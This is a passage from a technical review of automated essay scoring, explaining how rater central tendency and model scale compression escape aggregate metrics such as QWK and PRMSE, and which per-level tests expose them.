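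Testing a scorer against the same labels cannot reveal the missing 0.61 points. A scorer that reproduced the labels perfectly would have a spread ratio and a calibration slope of 1 and still underrate the best essays. If it instead gave every essay the mark it deserved, it would appear to exaggerate, because its scores would rise by 1.25 points for every one-point rise in the labels. Testing on held-out essays doesn't help, because the same raters marked them, and neither does adding a second human rater who also avoids the extremes.

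The usual statistical definition of a true score also hides the problem. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) estimates the highest QWK that a perfect scorer could reach on a given set of labels. The calculation treats an essay's true score as the average rating over a population of raters and assumes that individual errors average out to zero. If all raters avoid giving a 6, the true score includes that bias, and a scorer with the same bias could still reach the maximum QWK.

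If all the raters avoid extreme scores, detecting this requires a reference from outside their labels, such as a set of essays that a panel of experts has marked strictly against the rubric. Jin and Eckes point out that expert-scored sets are usually small and may cover only preselected levels. The experts can also avoid extreme scores themselves.

### Correcting the ratings before training

One remedy is to estimate each rater's habits and remove them from the scores before training. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) describes a rater model with parameters for severity and consistency, and a separate parameter for each rater's reluctance to move from one score to the next. The last can represent a rater who seldom gives a 6. The model estimates the ability behind each essay, and the scorer trains on those estimates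 instead of the raw marks.

In an earlier test of this approach, 38 recruited raters marked 1,805 essays from the original ASAP collection, with four raters per essay. The researchers made ten versions of the training data, each using one randomly chosen rater's mark for every essay. For every type of neural network tested, scorers trained on corrected scores agreed with one another better than those trained on raw marks, so the results depended less on who had marked which essay. The comparison covered all scores together, so it doesn't show whether predictions for the best and worst essays improved.

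The gain at the extremes is likely to be limited, for two reasons. First, the method converts an ability back into a mark by averaging the marks that all raters would be expected to give, which restores any caution they share. Second, the rater model assumes that abilities follow a bell curve. If its estimates are averages over the plausible abilities, as in Eckes and Jin's analysis, the estimate for an essay with only one or two ratings is already pulled toward the middle.

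According to KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, a later version trains the rater model and the scorer together and performs better overall. A separate study, *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?*, applied a rater model to essays with at least two ratings each, but adjusted only for severity to keep the model simple, so any central tendency stayed in the labels. *A new item response theory model for rater centrality*, by Qiu, Chiu and colleagues, proposes a model that estimates centrality, severity and inconsistency together.

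Jin and Eckes suggest the simpler step of dropping raters with strong central tendency from the training set, but this can remove much of the data. In the TestDaF set with 18 raters, dropping the five with a centrality above 1.2 would discard 31% of the ratings.

### More raters, or better-trained ones

Adding raters reduces noise. If the agreement of 0.745 between ASAP 2.0 raters is again taken as a correlation, and their errors are independent, the average of two ratings has a reliability (the share of its variance that reflects true differences between essays) of 0.85, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.92. A scorer that predicted true quality exactly would average 5.22 on essays that a single rater scored 6, 5.55 on essays whose two ratings averaged 6, and 5.76 on essays whose four ratings averaged 6. Adding raters doesn't remove a habit they all share, so if ten raters all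 give a 5 where a 6 is deserved, their average will still be 5.

Jin and Eckes, citing three earlier studies, describe central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, as highly resistant to training. They still recommend giving raters individual feedback on their scores, because raters may not notice the habit.

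## How can a scorer that misses the extremes still look good overall?

Even when the human ratings are accurate, a scorer can misjudge all of the best and worst essays and still pass the usual checks, because those checks measure performance across all essays together. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, essays rated 1, 5 or 6 make up only 15% of the total.

### Six common metrics

Most published evaluations use some of the same six metrics. *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for ETS's open-source toolkit RSMTool, gives formulas for five of them and replaces the sixth, mean absolute error, with mean squared error.

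- Exact agreement is the percentage of essays that get the same score from the model and the human rater.
- Agreement within one point, or adjacent agreement, is the percentage on which the two scores differ by one or less.
- Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction.
- Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1.
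- Standardised mean difference is the model's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores.
- QWK compares the squared disagreements between model and human with those that would arise by chance.

The formula for QWK is

1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)

and both sums run over every combination of a human score i and a model score j. O is the number of essays with that combination. E is the number there would be if the model gave each score as often as it does now, but without regard to the essay. The weight w is (i − j)² / (K − 1)², where K is the number of score levels, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

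A simpler form gives the same result. The (K − 1)² cancels, and dividing the top sum by the number of essays leaves the mean squared disagreement. The bottom sum becomes the mean squared disagreement between a human score and a model score drawn independently at random. That equals the two variances plus the squared difference of the means, so QWK is

1 − (mean squared disagreement) / (variance of human scores + variance of model scores + squared difference of means)

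RSMTool uses an equivalent version, twice the covariance divided by the same denominator, which also works for unrounded scores.

### A scorer that never uses three of the six levels

Imagine a scorer that gives every essay in the ASAP 2.0 sample the same score as the human rater, except that it turns 1s into 2s, and 5s and 6s into 4s.

The scorer is right on all 267 + 372 + 210 = 849 essays rated 2, 3 or 4, so its exact agreement is 84.9%. It is one point off on the 79 essays rated 1 and the 62 rated 5. Only the ten essays rated 6 are two points off, so its agreement within one point is 99.0%. The absolute errors add up to 79 + 62 + 20 = 161, a mean absolute error of 0.161. The squared errors add up to 79 + 62 + 40 = 181, a mean squared disagreement of 0.181.

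The human scores have a mean of 2.939 and a variance of 1.127. The model gives 346 2s, 372 3s and 282 4s, with a mean of 2.936 and a variance of 0.624. The squared difference of the means is 0.000009, so

QWK = 1 − 0.181 / (1.127 + 0.624 + 0.000009) = 0.897

The scorer's QWK is well above the 0.745 between human raters on ASAP 2.0, yet it gets all 151 essays at levels 1, 5 and 6 wrong. Its macro-averaged recall is 50%. This is the share of essays it scores correctly at each human-assigned level, averaged over the six levels.

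No real scorer could match single human ratings this closely, because the ratings contain random errors. If 0.745 is the reliability of one rating, Uto's formula gives √0.745, or 0.86, as the highest possible QWK against that rating. The imaginary scorer is still useful because its only errors are at the extremes, so any drop in a metric shows how heavily that metric penalises them.

### What each metric misses

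Three more imaginary scorers, applied to the same 1,000 essays, show where the metrics differ. The first gives every essay a 3. The second scores every essay one point too high, except that 6s stay at 6. The third scores every essay correctly except the ten best, which it gives a 1.

| | Never gives 1, 5 or 6 | Always gives 3 | One point too high | Gives 6s a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 84.9% | 37.2% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
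| Agreement within one point | 99.0% | 84.9% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.161 | 0.789 | 0.990 | 0.050 |
| Correlation | 0.94 | undefined | 0.996 | 0.89 |
| Standardised mean difference | −0.003 | 0.06 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| QWK | 0.90 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Macro-averaged recall | 50% | 17% | 17% | 83% |

Agreement within one point is the least informative metric here. The constant scorer reaches 84.9%, like the human rater in the earlier example who gave every essay a 3. Rangel and Davalos attribute their prompted models' high rates (82% to 95%) to the large share of essays rated 2, 3 or 4. The same models' exact agreement was only 36% to 49%.

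Exact agreement and mean absolute error show the constant scorer's failure, but they weight each score level by the number of essays in it. Of the four scorers, the one that gives the best essays the lowest mark does best on both metrics.

The standardised mean difference detects a scorer that is too harsh or too lenient overall, but it can miss compression completely because errors at opposite ends of the scale cancel. The scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6 adds 79 points in total to the weak essays and takes 82 from the strong ones, so its average falls by only 0.003. Errors cancel in real systems too. Kimi-K2.6, one of the models that Rangel and Davalos tested, had an average error of −0.01 but compressed the scale like the others.

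Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, point out that it can be high even when every prediction is too high by the same amount. A scorer that halved each human score's distance from the mean would also have a correlation of 1 with the human scores. They suggest reporting a rank correlation next to an agreement measure, because a scorer with a high rank correlation and low agreement puts essays in the right order but uses the scale differently from the raters.

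The constant scorer gets a QWK of 0 because its scores have no covariance with the human ratings. The scorer that is one point too high gets a much lower QWK than the one that never uses three levels. Yet the shift is easy to correct, whereas no adjustment can separate the 1s from the 2s once a scorer has given them all a 2.

### Why QWK barely registers compression

Uto writes QWK as the correlation multiplied by a factor for mismatched means and spreads. When the means are equal, the factor depends only on the spread ratio s, and equals 2s / (1 + s²). It falls slowly at first:

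| Spread ratio | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6 has a spread ratio of 0.74. Its QWK is its correlation, 0.936, multiplied by 0.958, so the narrower spread lowers its QWK by about 4%. A scorer that ranked the essays perfectly but shrank each score's distance from the mean to 41% of the correct distance would still have a QWK of 0.70. It would give 4.2 to essays that deserve a 6 and 2.1 to essays that deserve a 1.

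The scorer's results also depend on how many extreme essays the test set contains. With equal numbers of essays at all six levels, the scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6 would score any given essay the same way, but its exact agreement would be 50% and its QWK 0.74. Its standardised mean difference would be −0.20, because it never gives the top two levels but misses only one at the bottom.

Doewes and colleagues also found that QWK depends on how scores are distributed, using an ASAP question scored from 0 to 3. Their model agreed exactly with the human score on 66% of essays and had a QWK of 0.765. When they changed the table of results so that more of the agreements fell on a score of 1, keeping the total at 66%, QWK dropped to 0.599. In a more extreme example, two sets of 1,000 scores consisted almost entirely of 9s and differed on only four essays, yet QWK was 0.49. They advise looking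 at the whole agreement matrix as well as QWK.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommended against kappa because it depends on the mix of scores. They preferred the AC coefficient with quadratic weights, which assumes less agreement by chance when the scores are skewed. This would be worse than kappa for detecting compression. On the ASAP 2.0 counts, the AC coefficient is 0.98 for the scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6 and 0.92 for the scorer that always gives a 3. Yannakoudakis and Cummins also suggested macro-averaged error as a direction for future work, which would have revealed the problem with both scorers.

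### The thresholds for live use

Testing programmes often decide whether a scorer is good enough by comparing these metrics with fixed thresholds. The most widely used come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them, there are three:

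- QWK or correlation with human scores of at least 0.70
- a standardised mean difference below 0.15
- a QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters, a drop known as degradation

The reasoning behind 0.70 is that a scorer with that correlation accounts for about half the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49).

The scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6 easily passes all three tests. Its QWK is 0.90, its mean difference is −0.003, and it agrees with the human scores better than a second human rater would. The scorer that gives the best ten essays a 1 also passes all three. The scorer that is a point too high fails the mean difference test, at 0.93, and narrowly fails on QWK.

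The more realistic conditional-mean scorer from the earlier worked example also passes, with a QWK of 0.75, no mean difference and no degradation, even though it gives essays rated 6 an average score of 4.78. A scorer of this kind with an R² of 0.54 would just reach a QWK of 0.70 and would give 6s an average of 4.59.

The thresholds are minimum requirements, and Williamson and colleagues intended them as part of a wider evaluation that includes how a programme will use the scores. None of the three thresholds concerns particular score levels, though a testing programme could add such a check. The Texas Education Agency's 2024 study of hybrid scoring lists exact agreement and QWK, which are both aggregate measures, among its evaluation metrics.

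Software settings can also remove the lowest level from an evaluation. By default, RSMTool excludes responses with a human score of zero, so on a scale that starts at 0, the weakest responses don't affect any of the metrics unless the user changes the setting.

### PRMSE and the true score

All the metrics so far compare the model with observed human scores, so noisy ratings make a good scorer look worse. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) corrects for this by estimating how well the model predicts the true score, meaning the average an essay would receive from a very large number of raters. The formula is

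PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a scorer that does no better than always giving the average.

Nobody can observe the true scores, but two ratings of the same essays are enough to estimate both parts of the formula. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the variance of a single rater's error. Subtracting that variance from the model's mean squared error against single ratings gives its mean squared error against the true scores, and subtracting it from the variance of the ratings gives the variance of the true scores.

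The conditional-mean scorer with an R² of 0.6 has a mean squared error of 0.451 against one rating. The ratings have a variance of 1.127 and a reliability of 0.745, so rater error accounts for 0.287 of that variance. Subtracting 0.287 from the mean squared error leaves 0.163, and subtracting it from the variance leaves a true-score variance of 0.840, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.163/0.840, or 0.81.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They evaluated one simulated scorer, with an R² of 0.8 against the true scores, using pairs of raters whose correlation with each other ranged from 0.40 in the worst group to 0.80 in the best. Against the average of two raters, the scorer's R² varied from 0.43 to 0.71 although its scores never changed, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.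 Degradation, the usual way to allow for poor ratings, did not solve the problem and ranked some nearly perfect scorers below mediocre ones.

PRMSE is therefore better for comparing scorers across data sets with different raters.

### Does PRMSE reveal the loss at the extremes?

PRMSE is no better than QWK at revealing compression, and in one respect it is worse. Casabianca and colleagues split it into three parts:

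PRMSE = ρ² − ρ²(1 − γ)² − δ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's scores and the true scores, and δ is the difference between their means in standard deviations of the true scores. The ratio γ is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by ρ times that of the true scores. PRMSE is highest when γ is 1. The model's scores are then less spread out than the true scores unless ρ is 1, and this shrinkage minimises squared error.

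Suppose a scorer has a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores, and a developer can choose between two versions with the same average. One has the spread that PRMSE favours, and the other has the same spread as the true scores:

| | Spread ratio | Calibration slope | PRMSE | QWK against true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed version | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Stretched version | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

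PRMSE is slightly better for the version that underrates strong essays more, and QWK is slightly better for the other, so neither metric gives much reason to prefer one version. Haberman (2019), in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy*, stresses that the two kinds of measure suit different uses. PRMSE measures how well a scorer predicts, and the best predictions are somewhat compressed.

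Casabianca and colleagues tested how PRMSE behaves on real scores from an English test taken by 11,532 school pupils. They altered the automated scores in controlled ways for one writing question, which asked pupils to describe a picture and was scored from 0 to 2. The original scores had a PRMSE of 0.986 and a QWK of 0.896. Rescaling them to match the spread of the human ratings lowered PRMSE to 0.979 and raised QWK to 0.900, so the two measures moved in opposite directions, as in the table. The experiment did not include strong compression, but by the formula, halving the spread of these scores would still leave a PRMSE of about 0.74.

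They also mixed random noise into the scores to lower their correlation with the true scores, and narrowed the spread to match. At one noise level, 4% of pupils got the lowest score after rounding, compared with 7% from the human raters, a drop of nearly half. QWK, PRMSE and the mean difference were still acceptable. QWK was 0.737, PRMSE was 0.701, and the average score was 1.44 in both cases.

Based on these results, Casabianca and colleagues suggested a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, with other evidence needed for values up to about 0.95. Both imaginary scorers in the ASAP 2.0 example pass this minimum if the human scores are treated as the true scores. PRMSE is 0.84 for the scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6, and 0.78 for the scorer that gives a 1 to every essay that humans scored 6.

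In correcting for rater error, Loukina and colleagues assume that the errors average zero and do not depend on the true score. Errors from central tendency do depend on it, so PRMSE cannot detect central tendency that all the raters share. The QWK maximum that Uto estimates cannot detect it either.

PRMSE needs a fairly large sample, most of which comes from the middle of the scale. Loukina and colleagues recommend using it together with other metrics, and on at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses with two ratings. In ASAP 2.0, a random sample of that size would contain about ten essays rated 6.

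## Which tests reveal the bias, and which can mislead?

A test for mid-range bias has to report results for each score level. It also needs a second human rating of the same work, because some of these tests make even a careful person's scores look compressed. Per-level reporting is an established principle in educational measurement. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) notes that the standards published in 2014 by three American professional associations require testing programmes to report measurement error at several score levels unless they have evidence that it is constant.

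Most of the examples below use the conditional-mean scorer from the earlier worked example, which passes the usual thresholds.

### Compare the two score distributions

The quickest check is to count how often the model and the human raters gave each score. When Rangel and Davalos did this for their prompted models, 97% of the model scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Because the check doesn't involve matching scores essay by essay, a testing programme can repeat it on live essays that no human has marked, provided the students resemble those in the test set.

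The spread ratio is the spread of the model's scores divided by the spread of the human scores. On a random sample of essays, a ratio well below 1 is good evidence of compression, but a ratio near 1 doesn't rule it out. The calibration slope is the spread ratio multiplied by the correlation between model and human scores, so a scorer with a spread ratio near 1 and a weak correlation still has a shallow slope.

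*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a score without writing any text. On the relevance of article summaries, Jev's spread ratio was 1.10, but its correlation with the average of eight human ratings was only 0.38, so the slope was about 0.42. On the funniness of edited headlines, the spread ratio was 0.58 and the slope about 0.2. The spread ratio alone would have indicated a problem only for the headlines.

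### Tabulate recall and signed error at each level

Macro-averaged recall hides the separate figure for each level, so a report should list them all, with the signed error beside each. Signed error is the average of the model's score minus the human score, so a positive value means that the model scored too high. For the conditional-mean scorer, with predictions rounded to whole scores for the recall figures, the table looks like this:

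| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30% | 55% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 8% |
| Signed error | +0.78 | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.42 | −0.82 | −1.22 |

Overall, this scorer agrees exactly with the human rater on 54% of essays and has an average error of zero. The table shows that it scores two thirds of the 3s correctly but only one in twelve of the 6s. The signed error changes from positive to negative near the most common score, which is typical of mid-range bias, not leniency.

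Evaluators need to look at the results for all score levels together. A scorer that gave every essay a 6 would have perfect recall on the 6s and look excellent if only that level were reported, but its signed error on the 1s would be +5.

Evaluators often merge a score level with its neighbour when it has very few essays, and this can also mislead. Rangel and Davalos report that their median model gave a matching score to only 3% of the 72 essays that humans scored 5 or 6. Since 62 of those essays were 5s, the figure mostly describes the 5s.

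### Fit the calibration slope the right way round

To find the calibration slope, an evaluator plots the average predicted score at each human score and fits a straight line. The human score must be on the horizontal axis. If the axes are swapped, the conditional-mean scorer has a slope of exactly 1, because the essays it scores 4.8, for example, have an average human rating of 4.8. Reliability diagrams, the standard check for probability forecasts, also group cases by prediction, so they would not reveal this scorer's bias.

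The slope can also depend on how the line is fitted. A line fitted to all the essays mainly follows the middle levels, which contain most of the essays, while a line fitted to the six level averages gives every level equal weight. If the averages lie on a curve, the two slopes differ, so a report should state which one it gives.

A slope from a finite test set is an estimate and needs an interval. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* describes a bootstrap test, which recomputes the slopes on many random resamples of the test cases to see how much they vary. When scoring patients' clock drawings, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a slope 0.049 lower than a trained image model's, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0.002 to 0.096.

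### Report the macro-averaged error beside the plain one

Macro-averaged absolute error is the mean absolute error at each level, averaged over the levels:

(1 / K) × Σ over levels j of [ (1 / n(j)) × Σ over essays at level j of |model score − human score| ]

K is the number of levels and n(j) is the number of essays with a human score of j. The two measures are equal when every level has the same number of essays.

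*SemEval-2017 Task 4* (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017) used macro-averaged error as the main measure for a competition in which programs rated the sentiment of tweets about a topic on a five-point scale. The English test set had 12,379 tweets, of which 6,194 were neutral, 131 were in the most positive category and 177 were in the most negative. Over the whole set, a program that called every tweet neutral would have had a plain mean absolute error of 0.52 and a macro-averaged error of 1.20.

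Macro-averaging also changes the ranking of the four imaginary essay scorers:

| | Never gives 1, 5 or 6 | Always gives 3 | One point too high | Gives 6s a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain absolute error | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Macro-averaged absolute error | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Under macro-averaged error, the scorer that gives the best essays a 1 drops from first place to a tie with the scorer that is one point too high. This measure does not show whether scores are too high or too low, so the signed errors should be reported with it.

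The macro average also depends heavily on the rarest level. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, a one-point change in the model's score on one essay rated 6 moves the average 37 times as much as the same change on an essay rated 3.

Newer measures extend the idea to scorers that output a probability for each level. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (Thuy, Loginova and Benoit, 2025) proposes one for models that predict how hard an exam question is, where the middle levels also dominate. For each boundary between neighbouring levels, the balanced discrete ranked probability score takes the model's probability that the true level lies at or below the boundary, subtracts 1 if the true level is in that range and 0 if it isn't, and squares the result. It adds up the squares and weights the examples so that every level counts equally.

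Suppose an essay has a human score of 6, and a model gives it a 17% chance of being a 6, 55% of being a 5, 26% of being a 4 and 2% of being a 3. The probability of a 5 or below is 0.83, of a 4 or below 0.28 and of a 3 or below 0.02. The squares of these three probabilities add up to a penalty of 0.77. A model that gives the essay a single score of 5, with no probabilities, gets a penalty of 1, the same as its absolute error.

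The new measure therefore gives credit to a model that assigns some probability to a 6, and it allows a fair comparison between models that output probabilities and models that output a single score. For single scores, it ranks models exactly as macro-averaged absolute error does. Thuy and colleagues say that it avoids assuming that all levels are equally far apart, but it still gives every boundary the same weight. Like macro-averaged absolute error, it doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low.

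### Errors at the ends can only point inward

As with the TOEFL bands, errors at the ends of the scale can only point inward, so even random errors there can look like mid-range bias. For example, a scorer might copy the human score, then move a random 20% of essays up a point and another 20% down, skipping any move that would take an essay off the scale. Its average score would be 1.2 for the 1s, 5.8 for the 6s and exactly right for everything between. A line through the six averages would have a slope of 0.94, although nothing pulls the scores toward the common range.

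The levels next to the ends are a better test, because scores there can be either too high or too low. The random scorer scores as many 5s too high as too low. The conditional-mean scorer gives 73% of the 5s a lower score and fewer than 1% a higher one. It scores 41% of the 2s too high and 5% too low.

Another approach is to count inward errors at all levels and compare two scorers that face the same limits, as *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* does. The comparison should use inward errors as a share of each scorer's total errors, since a scorer that makes more errors of every kind will also make more inward ones.

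### A second human rater would look compressed too

Sorting essays by a human score that contains random error can also mislead. The essays that one rater scored 6 include some that deserve a 5 but that the rater read generously. A second rater has no reason to be generous to the same essays, so will give the group an average below 6.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) analyses a class whose marks raised suspicions of cheating. Students who score unusually high on the first exam, partly through luck, tend to score closer to their usual level on the next one, and marks also pile up at the maximum. The paper simulates exams with both effects and no cheating, so that a drop these effects could produce does not count as evidence of cheating. An evaluator can test a scorer the same way, by simulating an unbiased rater with realistic random errors and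 checking how compressed that rater's scores look.

If the two raters' errors are independent, the earlier formula for a model's predictions also gives the second rater's average, with the correlation between the raters in place of R². *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (Ormerod and Kehat, 2025) reports a QWK of 0.745 between human raters on ASAP 2.0. If the correlation is also 0.745, a second rater would give the essays the first rater scored 6 an average of 2.94 + 0.745 × 3.06, or about 5.2.

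This is again a linear approximation, and raters may make smaller or larger errors on the best essays than on ordinary ones. Uto shows that the QWK between two raters never exceeds their correlation, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

The published scores may also be more reliable than single ratings. The ASAP 2.0 essays come from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection. According to *Content vs. Form* (2026), the collection's raters scored independently, and a third rater settled disagreements where necessary. If the final scores are as reliable as an average of two ratings, a new rater would average about 5.55 on the essays marked 6. Under either assumption about reliability, the benchmark at the top of the scale is well below 6.

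An evaluator should therefore compare the model's curve with a second human's curve, not with the diagonal line of perfect agreement. For the conditional-mean scorer, the averages are:

| First rater's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater's average | 1.49 | 2.24 | 2.98 | 3.73 | 4.47 | 5.22 |
| Model's average | 1.78 | 2.38 | 2.98 | 3.58 | 4.18 | 4.78 |

At the top, the model is 1.22 points below the diagonal but only 0.44 below the second rater. At the bottom, it is 0.78 points above the diagonal but only about 0.3 above the second rater. The rest of each gap from the diagonal comes from random error in the first rater's scores.

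Dividing the model's slope by the second rater's slope removes the effect of that error, because both lines use the same first ratings and the error flattens both by the same factor. The result is how much the model's score rises for each point of true score. For the conditional-mean scorer, it is 0.60 / 0.745, or 0.81. The prompted models that Rangel and Davalos tested had a slope of about 0.37, which becomes 0.50 after the same division. Their compression is therefore much too strong for rater error to explain.

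With two independent ratings per essay, an evaluator can measure the human curve directly. The evaluator groups the essays by the first rater's score, averages the second rater's and the model's scores in each group, then swaps the raters and repeats. The score that defines the groups must exclude the second rating. An average of both ratings would include the second rater's own errors, making that rater look better than a new rater would.

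*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference affects overall agreement. Four people and an automatic judge scored the same images. The judge's QWK with individual people was 0.53 to 0.58, about the same as the average between two people, 0.53. Against the majority view of all four, the judge's QWK was 0.73. Comparing 0.73 with 0.53 would have made the judge look far better than a person, but most of the difference came from the more reliable reference.

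Uto makes a similar correction for essay scores that average two ratings. On the original ASAP collection, a standard scorer built on the language model BERT had an average QWK of 0.752, almost the same as the 0.754 between two raters. But Uto estimates that a scorer with as much error as one human rater would reach 0.805 against the averaged scores, so the BERT scorer falls short of a single rater. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applies the same principle to PRMSE by comparing the model's value with a second human rater's.

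Comparing human raters with each other can also confirm a weakness in a model. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, the models scored middling answers less well, but two human raters agreed about equally well on answers of all qualities, so the middling answers were not simply harder for everyone to mark.

The human curve depends on who the raters are. Jev's correlation with ratings of summary relevance was 0.60 for experts and 0.06 for crowd workers. Like any test against the same raters' scores, the curve cannot reveal a reluctance to use extreme scores if both raters share it.

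### How many extreme essays a test needs

A model that gets none of ten top essays right may still have a recall well above zero. If its true recall is p, the chance of ten misses in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its recall is therefore about 26%.

The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the number of 6s grows. The last column gives the margin of error on the average gap between the model and a second rater, assuming errors as large as those in the worked example, where the gap was 0.44.

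| Number of 6s in the test set | Highest recall compatible with no correct scores | 95% interval if half are correct | 95% margin on the gap to a second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 24% to 76% | ±0.47 |
| 29 | 10% | 33% to 67% | ±0.25 |
| 100 | 3% | 40% to 60% | ±0.13 |
| 156 | 2% | 42% to 58% | ±0.10 |

Ten essays at the top level are too few to tell whether the model is any worse there than a second rater. With 29, the gap is distinguishable from zero, and with 100 it can be measured fairly well. Even 100 essays per level leave a margin of error of ten percentage points either way on a recall of 50%, so they are too few to distinguish two scorers whose recall differs by a few points.

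Random sampling rarely provides 100 essays with the top score. The ASAP 2.0 test split used by Pu and colleagues has 2,596 essays, and only 29 of them are scored 6. The whole public set has 156 essays scored 6. At that rate, collecting 100 would take about 11,000 randomly chosen essays. Putting 100 of the 156 in a test set would leave 56 for training.

Small tests may contain no essays at the top level. Rangel and Davalos ran four proprietary models on 50 essays, and a random sample of that size from the same collection has about a 60% chance of containing no essay scored 6. At that size, the 95% intervals for QWK had a median half-width of 0.18.

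### What changes when every level has the same number of essays

The practical solution is to pick enough essays at each human score level. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* describes a test set with 100 clock drawings at each of six levels, except the lowest, which had only 97 available. Such a set measures the extremes as precisely as the middle. The per-level averages remain valid because the essays at each level are still typical of that level.

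The overall figures do not. These are the results for the conditional-mean scorer and a second human rater, both compared with the first rater, on a random set and on a set with equal numbers at all six levels:

| | Random sample | Equal numbers per level |
|---|---|---|
| Model's QWK | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Second rater's QWK | 0.745 | 0.86 |
| Model's mean squared error | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Model's average signed error | 0 | −0.22 |
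| Model's spread ratio | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Second rater's spread ratio | 1.00 | 0.85 |

On the balanced set, the model's QWK rises even though its squared error gets worse, because QWK divides the error by the spread of the scores, which is much wider in that set. The scorer that never gives a 1, 5 or 6 had a lower QWK on a balanced set, so resampling can move QWK in either direction. The model appears to match the second rater on the random sample but falls behind on the balanced set, because that set gives more weight to the levels where the model is weakest.

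An evaluator should compare a QWK from a balanced set with the agreement between human raters on that same set, not with the 0.70 threshold or published agreement on ordinary essays. The same applies to the spread ratio, whose benchmark is no longer 1 because the second rater's ratio falls to 0.85 on the balanced set.

To estimate how a scorer would perform on ordinary essays, an evaluator can weight each essay by the inverse of its chance of selection. In a set of 156 ASAP 2.0 essays per score level, each essay scored 6 would count once and each essay scored 3 about 40 times. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* applies this correction to a sample balanced across the automatic judge's scores. Without the correction, the estimated bias was off by more than 0.38 points in one experimental condition.

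That sample was drawn using the judge's scores, not human ones, which reverses the second trap. Some cases get a judge's top score because the judge erred, so human scores for the top-scored cases will average lower. An evaluator who uses a judge's scores to draw a balanced set can therefore conclude that the judge exaggerates when it does not. A report on a balanced test should state whose scores were used to select the cases.

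## How much accuracy do trained scorers lose at the lowest and highest levels?

In most studies that publish results for each level, trained scorers do worst at one or both ends of the scale. The loss ranges from a few tenths of a point to a near failure to recognise the lowest level. In one study of biology answers, however, scorers did worst in the middle of the scale. Many papers publish only aggregate metrics.

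### Gemma on TOEFL essays

The largest of these studies produced the TOEFL confusion matrix discussed earlier. Gayed used Gemma-3-27B, Google's open-weight language model, and trained a small set of added parameters while leaving the original model unchanged. The 480 training essays answered two questions and had human scores from 1.0 to 5.0 in half-point steps. The 12,100 test essays, from 2006 and 2007, answered eight other questions and included 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages.

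The public test collection gives only a band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores to bands, with 1.0 to 2.0 as low, 2.5 to 3.5 as medium, and 4.0 to 5.0 as high.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training essays | 9.6% | 54.6% | 35.8% |
| Test essays, human bands | 11.0% | 54.3% | 34.7% |
| Test essays, model's bands | 8.5% | 60.1% | 31.3% |

The model scored 42.3% of low essays and 27.0% of high essays as medium. The training and test essays had nearly the same mix of bands, so a mismatch between them does not explain this overuse of the medium band. The model's QWK was 0.702, just above the usual minimum of 0.70. Results varied little across essay questions, with QWK ranging from 0.677 to 0.730 and accuracy on low essays from 53.5% to 62.1%.

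These figures depend partly on where the band boundaries fall, so the model was not necessarily worse at the bottom than at the top. In the training set, 38 of the 46 low essays had a score of 2.0, only half a point below the medium band. Of the 172 high essays, 70 had a 4.0, the score nearest to medium. If the test essays are similar, a half-point error could move most low essays into the medium band, but fewer than half of the high ones.

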